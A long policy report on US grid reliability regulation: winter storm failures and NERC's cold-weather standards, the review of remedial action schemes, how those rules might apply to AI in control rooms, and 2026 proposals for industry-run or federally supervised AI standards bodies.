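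During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable in Texas for more than two days, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand. ERCOT cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand at the worst point, and grid operators to the north and east cut another 3,400. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, many for days in freezing homes, and at least 210 people died.

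| Storm | Generation lost | Demand cut at worst | Winter standard for power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | About 14,700 MW | 4,000 MW in Texas | None |
| January 2018 | About 15,000 MW | None | Voluntary guideline |
| February 2021 | 34,000 MW in Texas, on average over two days | 23,400 MW | Voluntary guideline |
| December 2022 | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW | Approved, not yet in force |

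Storm Elliott hit much of the eastern half of the country in December 2022. The storm saw 90,500 megawatts of generation fail, but across a far larger grid than Texas's, so operators cut less demand than they had in Texas. It was still the largest deliberate cut recorded in the eastern grid. FERC had approved the first winter standard sixteen months earlier, but it was not due to take effect until the following April.

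### The binding winter standards

The first standard, EOP-011-2, required owners to have a plan for cold weather, inspect and maintain their freeze protection, and train staff. It did not require a plant to be able to run at any particular temperature, which was a serious gap. After the 2021 storm, investigators found that 81% of the outages caused by freezing had happened at temperatures warmer than the unit's design limit. An owner could have stated that limit in a plan and passed an audit with equipment that would freeze before reaching it.

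NERC therefore wrote a second standard, EOP-012. *Mandatory Standards Modifications Underway*, the consultancy TRC's summary of the early proposals, lists annual training, allowance for the cooling effect of wind, and a plan to correct the cause of each freeze-related outage. The final standard also sets a design temperature from local weather records since 2000. A new plant must be able to run at that temperature for 12 hours in a 20 mph wind. Owners of existing plants must make them able to operate at that temperature or explain why they can't.

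FERC approved the first version in February 2023 but objected that owners could too easily exempt themselves by citing technical or commercial constraints. It also thought the repair deadlines were too loose. NERC had to revise the text twice.

| Standard | FERC approval | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2, winter plans and training | 24 August 2021 | 1 April 2023 |
| EOP-012-1, ability to run in extreme cold | 16 February 2023 | Replaced before it took effect |
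| EOP-012-2, with tighter terms | 27 June 2024 | 1 October 2024 |
| EOP-012-3, with narrower exceptions | 18 September 2025 | 1 October 2025 |

The first binding winter rule took effect more than twelve years after the Texas outages of 2011, and a rule on actual performance took another eighteen months. In June 2021, the Texas legislature ordered power plants to prepare for winter, and the state's utility commission had a binding rule in force by that December, less than ten months after that year's storm. The commission, a government agency that regulated directly, acted faster than NERC in this case, but it oversaw only one state's plants and had itself left winter preparation largely voluntary after 2011.

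The grid has handled later storms better. In January 2024, severe cold covered most of the United States, and grid operators declared five alerts at the highest level but did not have to cut off customers. NERC judged the damage to be much less severe than in similar earlier events.

Storm Fern, in January 2026, was the first major test after the strictest version of the standard took effect. Ice on trees and local lines left about a million people without power, but the bulk power system stayed intact and no operator cut customers' power to reduce demand. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive told Congress that this reflected years of winter preparation since the 2021 and 2022 storms. He has an interest in that explanation, but he still called the storm a "near-miss".

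His own account contains other explanations. The storm was less cold than forecast, and closed schools and businesses reduced demand. The gas supply held up much better than in earlier storms. The Department of Energy also issued twenty emergency orders, which let some plants run when they otherwise could not have. Losses were lower in 2024 and 2026, as one would expect if the standards worked, but two milder storms are not enough to show that they did. In March, NERC and FERC were preparing a joint review of Fern that would also look at the new winter standards.

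### Which failures could NERC have prevented?

The most obvious failure in February 2021 was the lack of a mandatory standard for protecting power plants from freezing. NERC and FERC had known since 2011 that plants were freezing, and since 2018 that voluntary advice had not solved the problem. Both had the legal power to start work on a standard, because section 215 applies in Texas even though FERC does not regulate most of the state's electricity market.

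A good winter standard would have helped a great deal, but it probably would not have kept every customer connected. Freezing caused 44% of the unplanned outages and output reductions that investigators counted. If those were of average size, preventing them all would have restored about 15,000 of the 34,000 megawatts missing in Texas. At the worst point, ERCOT was cutting 20,000 megawatts of demand. On this rough estimate, operators might have managed with much smaller cuts under a perfect standard, perhaps rotated among customers for about an hour at a time.

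Fuel problems caused another 31%, most of them in the supply of natural gas. Wells and processing plants froze, and some lost electricity when utilities cut power to reduce demand. NERC can require a power plant to protect its own pipes, but it has no authority over the wells and pipelines that supply the plant. No equivalent body writes reliability standards for gas. Investigators also attributed about a quarter of the failures in the 2022 storm to fuel.

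The freeze-protection standard EOP-011-2 took effect about three months after the 2022 storm because of its implementation period. Even if it had been in force, an owner could have complied and still had a plant freeze, since about 80% of the units with freezing problems froze at temperatures above their documented minimum. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 41% of the failures. These faults became more common as the temperature fell, but a freeze-protection standard addresses them only indirectly.

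NERC cannot order new capacity either, but it can publish warnings. *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Moura and Hegerle, 2026) measures the risk of shortage against the usual target of one day in ten years. Robb told Congress that 13 of NERC's 23 assessment areas face problems supplying enough power over the next decade. He asked lawmakers and regulators to speed up permits for lines and plants and to manage the retirement of old ones. A utility that follows every NERC standard could still run short of power if they do not act.

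### The case for and against the regime

The best argument for mandatory standards is that grid operators have become better at stopping a shortage from turning into a collapse. Early on 15 February 2021, the frequency of the Texas grid fell below 59.4 cycles per second and stayed there for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, relays would have started to disconnect more generators, and the whole grid might have failed. ERCOT's operators ordered enough customers cut off to bring the frequency back up. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators could not see the danger and cut off no customers. Binding standards now require operators to have the training and authority to order such cuts.

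However, ERCOT had also cut demand to protect its grid in April 2006, before any of the standards were binding. Competent operators existed under the voluntary system too. The standards may have helped weaker companies more, and an industry-wide average would partly hide that effect.

Huntoon, an energy lawyer who has represented several large power companies, argues that the standards have had "little measurable impact on reliability". He contends that rules can prevent relatively few outages and that the value of the load saved has been small. He thinks NERC should start from the causes of outages and compare the costs and benefits of each remedy. The figures for trees and relays are evidence against the broadest version of his claim, but they measure errors and equipment failures, not how many customers kept their power.

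The winter storms make his demand to work backwards from causes harder to dismiss. By 2011 investigators had identified frozen equipment as a cause of large power cuts, but NERC did not put a binding rule into force until 2023. Macey and colleagues argue more generally that NERC has failed to keep pace with changes in the grid. Yet the same history is also evidence against voluntary guidance, which the industry had for most of that period and which did not prevent the failures of 2018 or 2021. It is stronger evidence against how NERC and FERC chose their priorities than against binding standards.

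## How do the grid's rules approve automatic action, and do they cover AI?

A company must get its Reliability Coordinator's approval before using an automatic system that trips a power plant or cuts off customers when lines fail elsewhere. NERC has no comparable procedure for AI. Some of its binding standards would still apply to an AI system, depending on what the system does and which equipment it can reach. But NERC's advice on AI in control rooms is voluntary, and NERC has no authority over companies that only supply the software.

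### Remedial action schemes

A protective relay disconnects equipment that has a fault. A remedial action scheme protects the wider grid after a fault or other disturbance. Engineers list in advance the conditions it detects and the corrective actions it takes, such as tripping a generator or shedding load. A utility may install a scheme because operators could not react in time, or because it costs less than building another line.

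These schemes can also do harm if nobody has properly studied their effects, as happened at San Onofre during the 2011 Southwest blackout. NERC had adopted a standard on such schemes in 2005, but the standard left important details to the regions, and FERC took no action on it in 2007.

NERC's board adopted a full replacement, PRC-012-2, in May 2016, and FERC approved it in September 2017 in Order No. 837. The order, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*, gives the standard's purpose as keeping the schemes from introducing "unintentional or unacceptable reliability risks". NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* allowed companies 36 months to prepare, so the standard took effect in January 2021, more than nine years after the blackout.

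### How a scheme gets approval

NERC's standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) places the first duty on whoever owns all or part of the scheme, which may be a transmission company, a power plant owner or a local distribution company. Before switching the scheme on, the owner must send the Reliability Coordinator a description of the conditions that trigger it, the actions it takes, and its detection logic and settings. The owner must also supply studies of how the grid would respond, including if the scheme acted by mistake or one of its components failed.

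The Reliability Coordinator has four full calendar months to review the design and reply in writing, unless the two sides agree on another schedule. Its engineers check whether the planned actions would solve the problem quickly enough, whether the logic connects each action to the right conditions, and whether the scheme could interfere with other automatic systems. They can ask outside experts for help, but those experts have no say in the decision.

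The scheme may enter service only after the owner has resolved every reliability issue to the Reliability Coordinator's satisfaction. If the scheme affects more than one Reliability Coordinator's area, each coordinator must approve it. The standard sets no deadline for resolving the issues, because NERC expects an owner who wants the scheme running to respond quickly.

The Reliability Coordinator, not NERC or FERC, approves individual schemes. NERC gave it that job because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than other companies to have a stake in the scheme. But Reliability Coordinators, such as PJM and MISO, are registered entities, so one part of the industry reviews another. A Regional Entity can check that a review took place and penalise a late one, but the quality of the approval depends on the Reliability Coordinator's engineers.

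### An example with two lines

A hypothetical power plant has two 450-megawatt generators and three lines to the rest of the grid. The North and South lines can each carry 600 megawatts, and the older East line can carry 500. If any one line fails, the other two can carry the plant's full 900 megawatts (ignoring how the power would divide between them). If North and South both fail, the East line has to carry all 900 megawatts, 80% more than its limit.

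The owner proposes a scheme that trips the second generator if both the North and South lines are out and the plant is producing more than 500 megawatts. The first generator can then keep running within the East line's limit.

The controller has only three yes-or-no inputs: whether the North line is out, whether the South line is out, and whether output is above 500 megawatts. These give eight combinations, and the controller trips the generator in one of them. An engineer can check all eight on paper, and a technician can test them at the substation.

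The reviewers must also consider what happens if a faulty component makes the controller trip the generator needlessly. The grid would lose up to 450 megawatts. PRC-012-2 requires the grid to remain stable after such a mistake, without a cascade and with voltages and equipment within their limits. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion should pass, because the mistake removes only one generator.

If the controller fails to act, the East line may overload and disconnect, and the whole plant would be lost. The standard therefore also requires the grid to meet its normal performance requirements even if one component fails. The usual remedy is a second controller, but this brings a new risk if either controller can trip the generator. Suppose each controller misses 1% of the emergencies in which it should act, wrongly trips the generator in 1% of the disturbances in which it should not, and errs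 independently of the other.

| Design | Misses an emergency | Trips by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
| Two controllers, either of which can trip the generator | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Three controllers, two of which must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

With three controllers, at least two must be wrong at once, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. NERC accepts such voting designs as protection against mistaken trips. But the calculation fails if the controllers share a flaw, as FirstEnergy's main and backup alarm servers did in 2003. PRC-012-2 tests for the malfunction of a single component, so engineers have to find any shared design error in the review or later testing.

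The Reliability Coordinator can designate a scheme "limited impact" if it decides that the scheme could not cause or contribute to a cascade or similar collapse, either by acting wrongly or by failing to act. Such schemes do not have to pass the two single-component tests. The western region's older criteria for a comparable category included limits of 300 megawatts of lost load and 1,000 megawatts of lost generation. The invented plant would fall within the second limit even if it lost all 900 megawatts.

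The review is manageable because people have listed the triggers and actions in advance and because a mistake can do only limited damage. The controller connects only to the second generator's breaker, so it could not trip anything else even if its logic were completely faulty.

### Duties after approval

An approved scheme can become unsafe as the grid around it changes, so a Planning Coordinator, the organisation that studies how a wide area of the grid will perform in future years, has to re-evaluate it. The scheme's owner has most of the other continuing duties.

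| Duty | Responsible | Interval or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate whether the scheme still works and its mistakes remain tolerable | Planning Coordinator | At least every five full calendar years |
| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate when expected | Owner | Within 120 full calendar days, or on an agreed schedule |
| Submit a plan to correct a deficiency | Owner | Within six full calendar months |
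| Test how the whole scheme functions | Owner | At least every six full calendar years, or twelve for limited-impact schemes |
| Update the database of schemes | Reliability Coordinator | At least every twelve full calendar months |

The owner must analyse every operation, even those that seem to have gone well. The analysis must establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had any harmful side effects. For schemes that existed when the standard took effect, the first five-year evaluations were due by the end of 2025.

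Testing is less frequent. Some regions had tested schemes more often than every six years, and NERC describes the longer intervals as a compromise between the cost of testing and the danger of hidden faults. An owner may test a scheme in segments and can count a correct operation during a real disturbance as a test.

Changes that require a new approval include those to the conditions the scheme monitors, its actions, its level of redundancy, its hardware (apart from like-for-like replacements) and its logic (apart from corrections of errors). If a utility connected a new substation halfway along the invented plant's North line, the controller would have to detect the loss of either half, so the owner would need approval again. The owner could lower the 500-megawatt threshold to 450 megawatts without a new approval, because PRC-012-2 does not treat a change in a trigger level alone as a functional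 modification.

### Duties that keep people in charge

Remedial action schemes act without an operator's approval at the time, because people make the decisions earlier, when they design and review the schemes. People direct most other real-time operations. Under NERC standard PER-003, Reliability Coordinators, transmission operators and the organisations that balance supply and demand must staff their real-time positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training.

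In 2016 NERC's board adopted another standard, PER-006-1, to require companies to train relevant staff on protection systems and remedial action schemes.

Another standard, TOP-001, turns the authority to intervene into a duty. Alberta's version, which the provincial grid operator AESO published and which takes effect in January 2028, requires the operator of a transmission facility to maintain the reliability of its area "via its own actions or by issuing operating instructions". The US standard contains the same basic duty. A company that receives such an instruction must follow it unless doing so would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal. An operator who delays shedding load, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003, can therefore put the company in breach.

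These rules do not require a person to take every action. TOP-001 places its duty on the company, which can act through automatic equipment. But NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, and an AI system's message to another company's power plant would not easily meet that definition. An AI system that only recommends an action avoids this difficulty, since a discussion of options is not an instruction. It also avoids any test of competence, because NERC certifies the operator and not the software the operator relies on.

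### NERC's advice on AI

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper, with an industry survey, on AI in real-time operations. It covers narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and counts generative tools in that category. According to the paper, the operator "should have the final input".

Under this wording, an operator could have the final input by approving each instruction, being able to cancel one, or choosing the limits within which the system acts alone. Generative tools are also hard to classify as narrow AI. A utility might use a language model only to summarise outage reports, which is a narrow use, but the same model could draft switching instructions if someone gave it the data and asked.

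The white paper is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking a standard. The failure of NERC's voluntary winter guideline is a reason for caution about relying on guidance. But NERC issued that guideline after frozen plants had already caused large power cuts, and AI in control rooms has no similar record.

AI is moving closer to the decisions that the white paper discusses. In a talk from Idaho National Laboratory, *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Electric Grid Operations*, Stolworthy (2026) warned of new openings for attackers, doubts about the integrity of models and problems in how people work with automation. Knuckey argued in a column for RTO Insider that the industry should quickly define "reliable AI" or risk "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism". The comparison is fair for a remedial action scheme, whose eight combinations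 always produce the same eight results, but less fair for the control room as a whole, because people there have always made decisions that nobody could fully predict.

By early December 2026 neither NERC nor FERC appeared to have followed the white paper with a binding rule on AI in control rooms. NERC had instead joined SAFERai.power, a voluntary project announced in August by EPRI (2026), a non-profit research organisation for the electricity industry. Its other founding members include PJM, MISO, Microsoft, NVIDIA and many utilities. The project plans to produce an open-source tool for assessing particular applications and a common risk framework covering failure modes, levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use. NERC's chief executive said the effort would "lay the foundation" for work with the industry on AI's risks. The framework could eventually inform a standard, but utilities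 are not required to use it.

Other public bodies have also mostly offered advice or asked questions. *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarises four principles from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA for using AI with industrial control equipment. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination of the subject. In September, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reported that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and that regulators saw new risks to critical infrastructure.

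### Binding standards that may apply to AI

An AI system could need approval under PRC-012-2 if it worked like a remedial action scheme. Suppose a utility let an AI system lower a specific plant's output whenever the load on a specific line passed a set limit. The system would detect a predetermined condition and take a predetermined action, so there would be a good case for treating it as a remedial action scheme, whatever software it used.

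A more flexible system that worked out for itself when to act might not be subject to the review, because NERC's definition refers to predetermined conditions. The definition also excludes automatic sequences that an operator starts by hand, so an AI system that prepared instructions and waited for approval would probably not qualify either. PRC-012-2 may therefore apply most clearly to the AI systems that are easiest to predict. Even for those, it is uncertain whether retraining would count as a change of logic, which needs approval, or as a change of settings, which does not.

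NERC's cybersecurity standards apply more widely, because they cover the computers that monitor or control the bulk power system. NERC wrote almost all of them before generative AI became important, and a February post on Energy Central points out that they "say nothing at all either for or against it". The post describes grid security specialists discussing how, rather than whether, to expand the standards so that utilities could use AI with covered systems.

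An AI system with access to those computers must meet the existing requirements on access, changes and vulnerabilities. Mondaq warns that this may be difficult if the supplier updates the model often or if the model runs with little human oversight. One of the standards, CIP-010, requires a utility to keep a record of the approved configuration of each covered system and to control changes to it. But according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a supplier can update a model and alter how a tool behaves without changing anything in the utility's record. This is most likely with a tool that runs on the supplier's servers and only gives advice. The utility's operators might receive different recommendations even though its equipment had not changed.

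Mondaq notes that it is also unsettled whether a company faces the same penalties when an AI system's decision causes a violation as when a person's does. It probably does, because the standards place duties on registered companies and seldom specify who or what must make a decision, and a utility is already responsible for how it sets its relays. The size of the fine could still differ. Under NERC's penalty guidelines, a utility that had tested the system and reported its error would have a better case for a lower fine than one that had switched it on without testing it.

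### Suppliers outside NERC's authority

Section 215 does not cover a company that only sells an AI model to a utility, so NERC cannot register the company, audit its tests or fine it for a defect.

NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, instead makes the utility responsible. The utility must have a plan for assessing the cybersecurity risks of products and suppliers, and must follow it when buying equipment or software for its more important control systems. The plan must cover, among other things, how the supplier will report security incidents and how the utility will verify that software is genuine. But the requirement doesn't cover the terms of the contract or whether the supplier keeps to them.

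A utility that wants to know how a model was tested therefore has to bargain for the information. A large utility may succeed, but a rural cooperative has little leverage over a company that sells the same model to millions of other customers. If the supplier refuses, the utility can look for another product, limit what the AI system can do or go without it. EPRI's project may make bargaining easier through its planned standard templates for the evidence that providers and deployers should supply, but suppliers will not be required to take part.

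A supplier could come under NERC's authority by taking on a different role. An AI company that ran power plants for their owners, for example, would probably have to register as a generator operator and meet the same standards as any other.

AI companies may also join the registry because of the electricity they use. The uses covered by NERC's proposed definitions for large computing sites, reproduced by PJM (2026), include "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery". But a developer registered for its data centre would have no duties to NERC for the advice its model gave in a utility's control room.

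## Who has proposed a similar body for AI, and what would it approve?

In 2024 Christopher Covino, a cybersecurity policy adviser, proposed that Congress regulate AI developers through an industry body like NERC. Most later plans were based on FINRA, the securities regulator. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of them, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing a voluntary body without government supervision. Most of these plans provide for checking an AI model before its developer releases it, but not for deciding what a utility may let the model do on the grid.

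### Covino's grid model

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Covino argued that US policy was putting duties on the wrong companies. A Senate roadmap of May 2024 had encouraged rules for deployers, such as banks and hospitals, without comparable rules for developers. Covino compared this to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He also cited the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that led Delta to cancel flights. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, but he expected CrowdStrike to escape legal consequences.

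Under Covino's plan, an industry body would write and enforce standards for developers, and a government agency would approve the standards and request new ones. He thought the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could grow into this role, much as NERC had grown out of a voluntary council. Congress would have to choose a technically competent agency to supervise the body and let civil society take part. Covino admitted that nobody was ready for the plan yet and that the grid's arrangement had taken decades to develop.

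The plan borrows NERC's procedures but changes whom the rules bind. NERC's standards bind utilities but not their software suppliers, so an exact copy would reproduce the imbalance that Covino criticised. Congress would have to give the AI body authority over suppliers to correct it.

Covino began his political argument with California's SB-1047, a bill that originally would have created a state division to write and enforce standards for AI developers. The AI industry opposed it, and legislators changed it heavily. He thought Republicans and industry lobbyists would block any federal version. He considered self-regulation more promising because Republicans had sponsored a bill for a non-government body to write cybersecurity standards for water utilities, and the water industry had supported it.

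The water bill showed that this design could attract politicians who usually oppose regulation. But the bill, though it had sponsors, was still far from becoming law, and Covino conceded that small water utilities have far less influence than large technology companies. He expected AI developers to prefer the status quo at first and later to accept self-regulation as the lesser of two evils, and within two years several of them were asking for it.

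### Thomas's supervised body

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) set out his plan in April and revised it in July. He wants binding rules because a developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and may lose customers to rivals that test less.

His April article gives an example of how approval might work. If a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that released it anyway would face fines and a suspension of the model.

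Congress would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to join. In the July version, the government supervisor would set the membership threshold, because existing members could gain by moving it. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or sit on the board.

#### The board

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry. His model is FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Member companies would elect the industry's governors. In April he proposed one seat for each company, but he later dropped the idea because it would make the board too large and help individual companies push rules that favoured them.

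A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. On a board of FINRA's size, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate. Thomas intends this rule to produce governors whom companies respect, but companies could use it to keep out a strict regulator. He does not explain what would happen if the two groups disagreed.

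The supervisor could veto a successful candidate. Only the board could remove a member, and terms would be staggered and last more than four years, so a new president could not replace the whole board at once. The board would approve rules drafted by its technical staff, with help from engineers on loan from the companies. NERC's board, by comparison, votes on text that the industry has already approved.

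#### Rules and the power to overrule

Thomas expects that an industry body under no outside pressure would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. He considers FERC's power to request a standard too weak on its own, so he would add the SEC's power to change the rules. The supervisor he proposes could request a rule, due by a legal deadline, and impose its own if the body failed to produce a good one.

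If the supervisor gave the body 180 days to write a rule on containing AI agents during hacking tests, and the body proposed only that each developer keep a written policy, the supervisor could impose a stricter rule. FERC, by contrast, had to wait while NERC revised its cold-weather standard twice.

Thomas's supervisor would still face delays. It would have to invite public comment on its request, stay within the subjects listed in the law, give reasons for its rule and perhaps defend it in court. He proposes these limits because a politically motivated supervisor could otherwise take over writing the rules. The supervisor would also have to approve every rule the body wrote, partly to meet a constitutional objection to private rule-making.

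#### Audits, penalties and money

Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit a developer's choice of data, its training methods and its monitoring after release. Most disputes would end in a settlement that corrected the problem. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor would concentrate on violations that called for large fines or suspending a model. The supervisor could also punish the body for failing to enforce its rules.

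Thomas estimates that the body would need to pay about $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, so a technical staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year. In April he proposed that AI developers pay fees to fund it. In July he proposed charging the companies that provide computing power instead, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. Spreading the cost this way resembles the law's requirement that NERC share its costs among end users of electricity, and it would also make the body less dependent on any one developer.

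Thomas also proposes an industry-wide committee modelled on NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would form the committee and could warn the board of new risks. The officers who sign off safety evaluations might also need a licence, somewhat as control-room operators need a NERC certificate. But these officers would work for the developer and might never see the control room where a utility uses its model.

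#### The supervisor

Thomas would build the supervising agency from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models. He rejects the SEC because it lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats. He also rejects the Department of Energy, FERC's parent department, because it has no regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. The focus on energy would be less of a problem for a body that only approves AI in power systems, where knowledge of energy would help.

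The full plan needs an act of Congress. Until then, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust liability. CAISI could approve the developers' standards, and the government could buy AI only from companies that met them.

### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury plan

Within three months of Thomas's first article, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the Treasury Secretary had each backed a body modelled on FINRA. The government was already seeking access to new models before their release. An executive order signed in early June set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. According to BGR Group (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The Commerce Department then used export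 controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest model, and lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

Google published its framework in June and called the proposed body a "FARO". Thomas reports that it would extend the rules to foreign models and, in the long run, have each country test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded, federally supervised standards body and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Ramzanali and Lenhart note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised his essay.

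In June, OpenAI had instead called for a stronger CAISI in a blueprint analysed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The blueprint would also turn recent state AI safety laws, including California's and New York's, into federal law and then stop states from making their own.

Bloomberg reported that administration officials were considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with help from the industry (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to Thomas, and the regulator would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July.

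Three policy researchers argued in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that whether such a regulator succeeded would depend on its design. Most of the design choices were still open. Thomas found rough agreement that models should meet the body's standards before deployment, but the plans did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed the result. Congress had settled both points for the grid in section 215.

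The plan for federal supervision stalled in September, when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

### The companies' Standards Authority

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

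The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how the companies' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays the report, describes a dispute over whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members of the working group wanted it to because they thought CAISI lacked the resources for thorough testing.

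The companies first wanted a federal supervisor, but the White House told them to agree within the industry before the government became involved. Some company representatives still hoped for an official role later. NERC's founders, by contrast, wanted to keep the government out. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. The result may therefore be similar for some time, since the early NERC could not penalise its members either.

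A voluntary Authority would resemble FINRA only in part. Expulsion from FINRA can end a brokerage firm's business because the firm must belong to trade securities, but a developer that left a voluntary Authority could keep releasing models. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

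There was no confirmed launch by early December 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and several others attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

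Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to prevent the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. An internal team checks these controls, and an outside auditor assesses whether they work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and must make sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories face no legal penalty for breaking the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, use tests of different difficulty and both report that their controls work. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might narrow these differences.

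On 3 December administration officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then. In December it was therefore too early to judge whether the companies were keeping their promises.

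The accord's text leaves open the possibility of a law "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which adds that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar provisions on risk management and independent evaluation. In October the president also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. They are supposed to consult critical infrastructure providers, so utilities could raise the use of AI in control rooms.

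### A new federal agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce the rules directly. They argue that the government has built up a "regulatory debt" by applying old laws to technologies they were not written for. The export controls on Anthropic were a recent example. Citing the legal scholars Meyer and Sitaraman, they describe such presidential action as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation.

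Their agency would require safety testing and transparency, but would also promote competition and protect personal data. They think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but are incomplete, because AI companies depend on data and cloud services and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. A body like NERC, with a single task, would have to leave competition and data protection to other regulators.

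An agency can also write a rule without first getting the industry's agreement. The Texas utility commission, for example, had a binding winter rule in force more than a year before NERC did. But Thomas doubts Congress would let an agency pay enough to hire the engineers it needs.

Creating either an agency or a supervised industry body with compulsory membership would require legislation. Bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports or ways to shut down a dangerous system, but Tam found in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none had become law.

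The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects somewhat. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. Overriding a presidential veto would take eleven Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans, which he expects to be hard. He sees better chances for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress.

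### Licensed private verifiers

Other plans would have government-licensed private firms do the checking. In a "regulatory market", a government-organised group of experts sets the results AI companies must achieve and licenses auditors to check that they do. A developer cannot deploy a model without an auditor's approval. The government decides what counts as safe enough without having to prescribe every test, and the auditors do not work for an industry body.

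Thomas objects that the experts could not tell whether an auditor's results were valid without running their own tests, so they would have to repeat the auditor's work. Experience with the grid suggests that they might not have to repeat all of it. Reviewing a sample of cases, as NERC and FERC staff do with the Regional Entities, can show that auditors followed the procedure, but only new tests would show what the auditors had missed.

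Under a related plan called "private governance", an AI company may choose a government-certified private body to join and get protection from some lawsuits in return. If one member's safety failure leads the government to withdraw the body's certificate, every member loses that protection, so each company has a reason to join a strict body and watch the other members. Thomas thinks this pressure would be weak in small bodies for specialised uses of AI.

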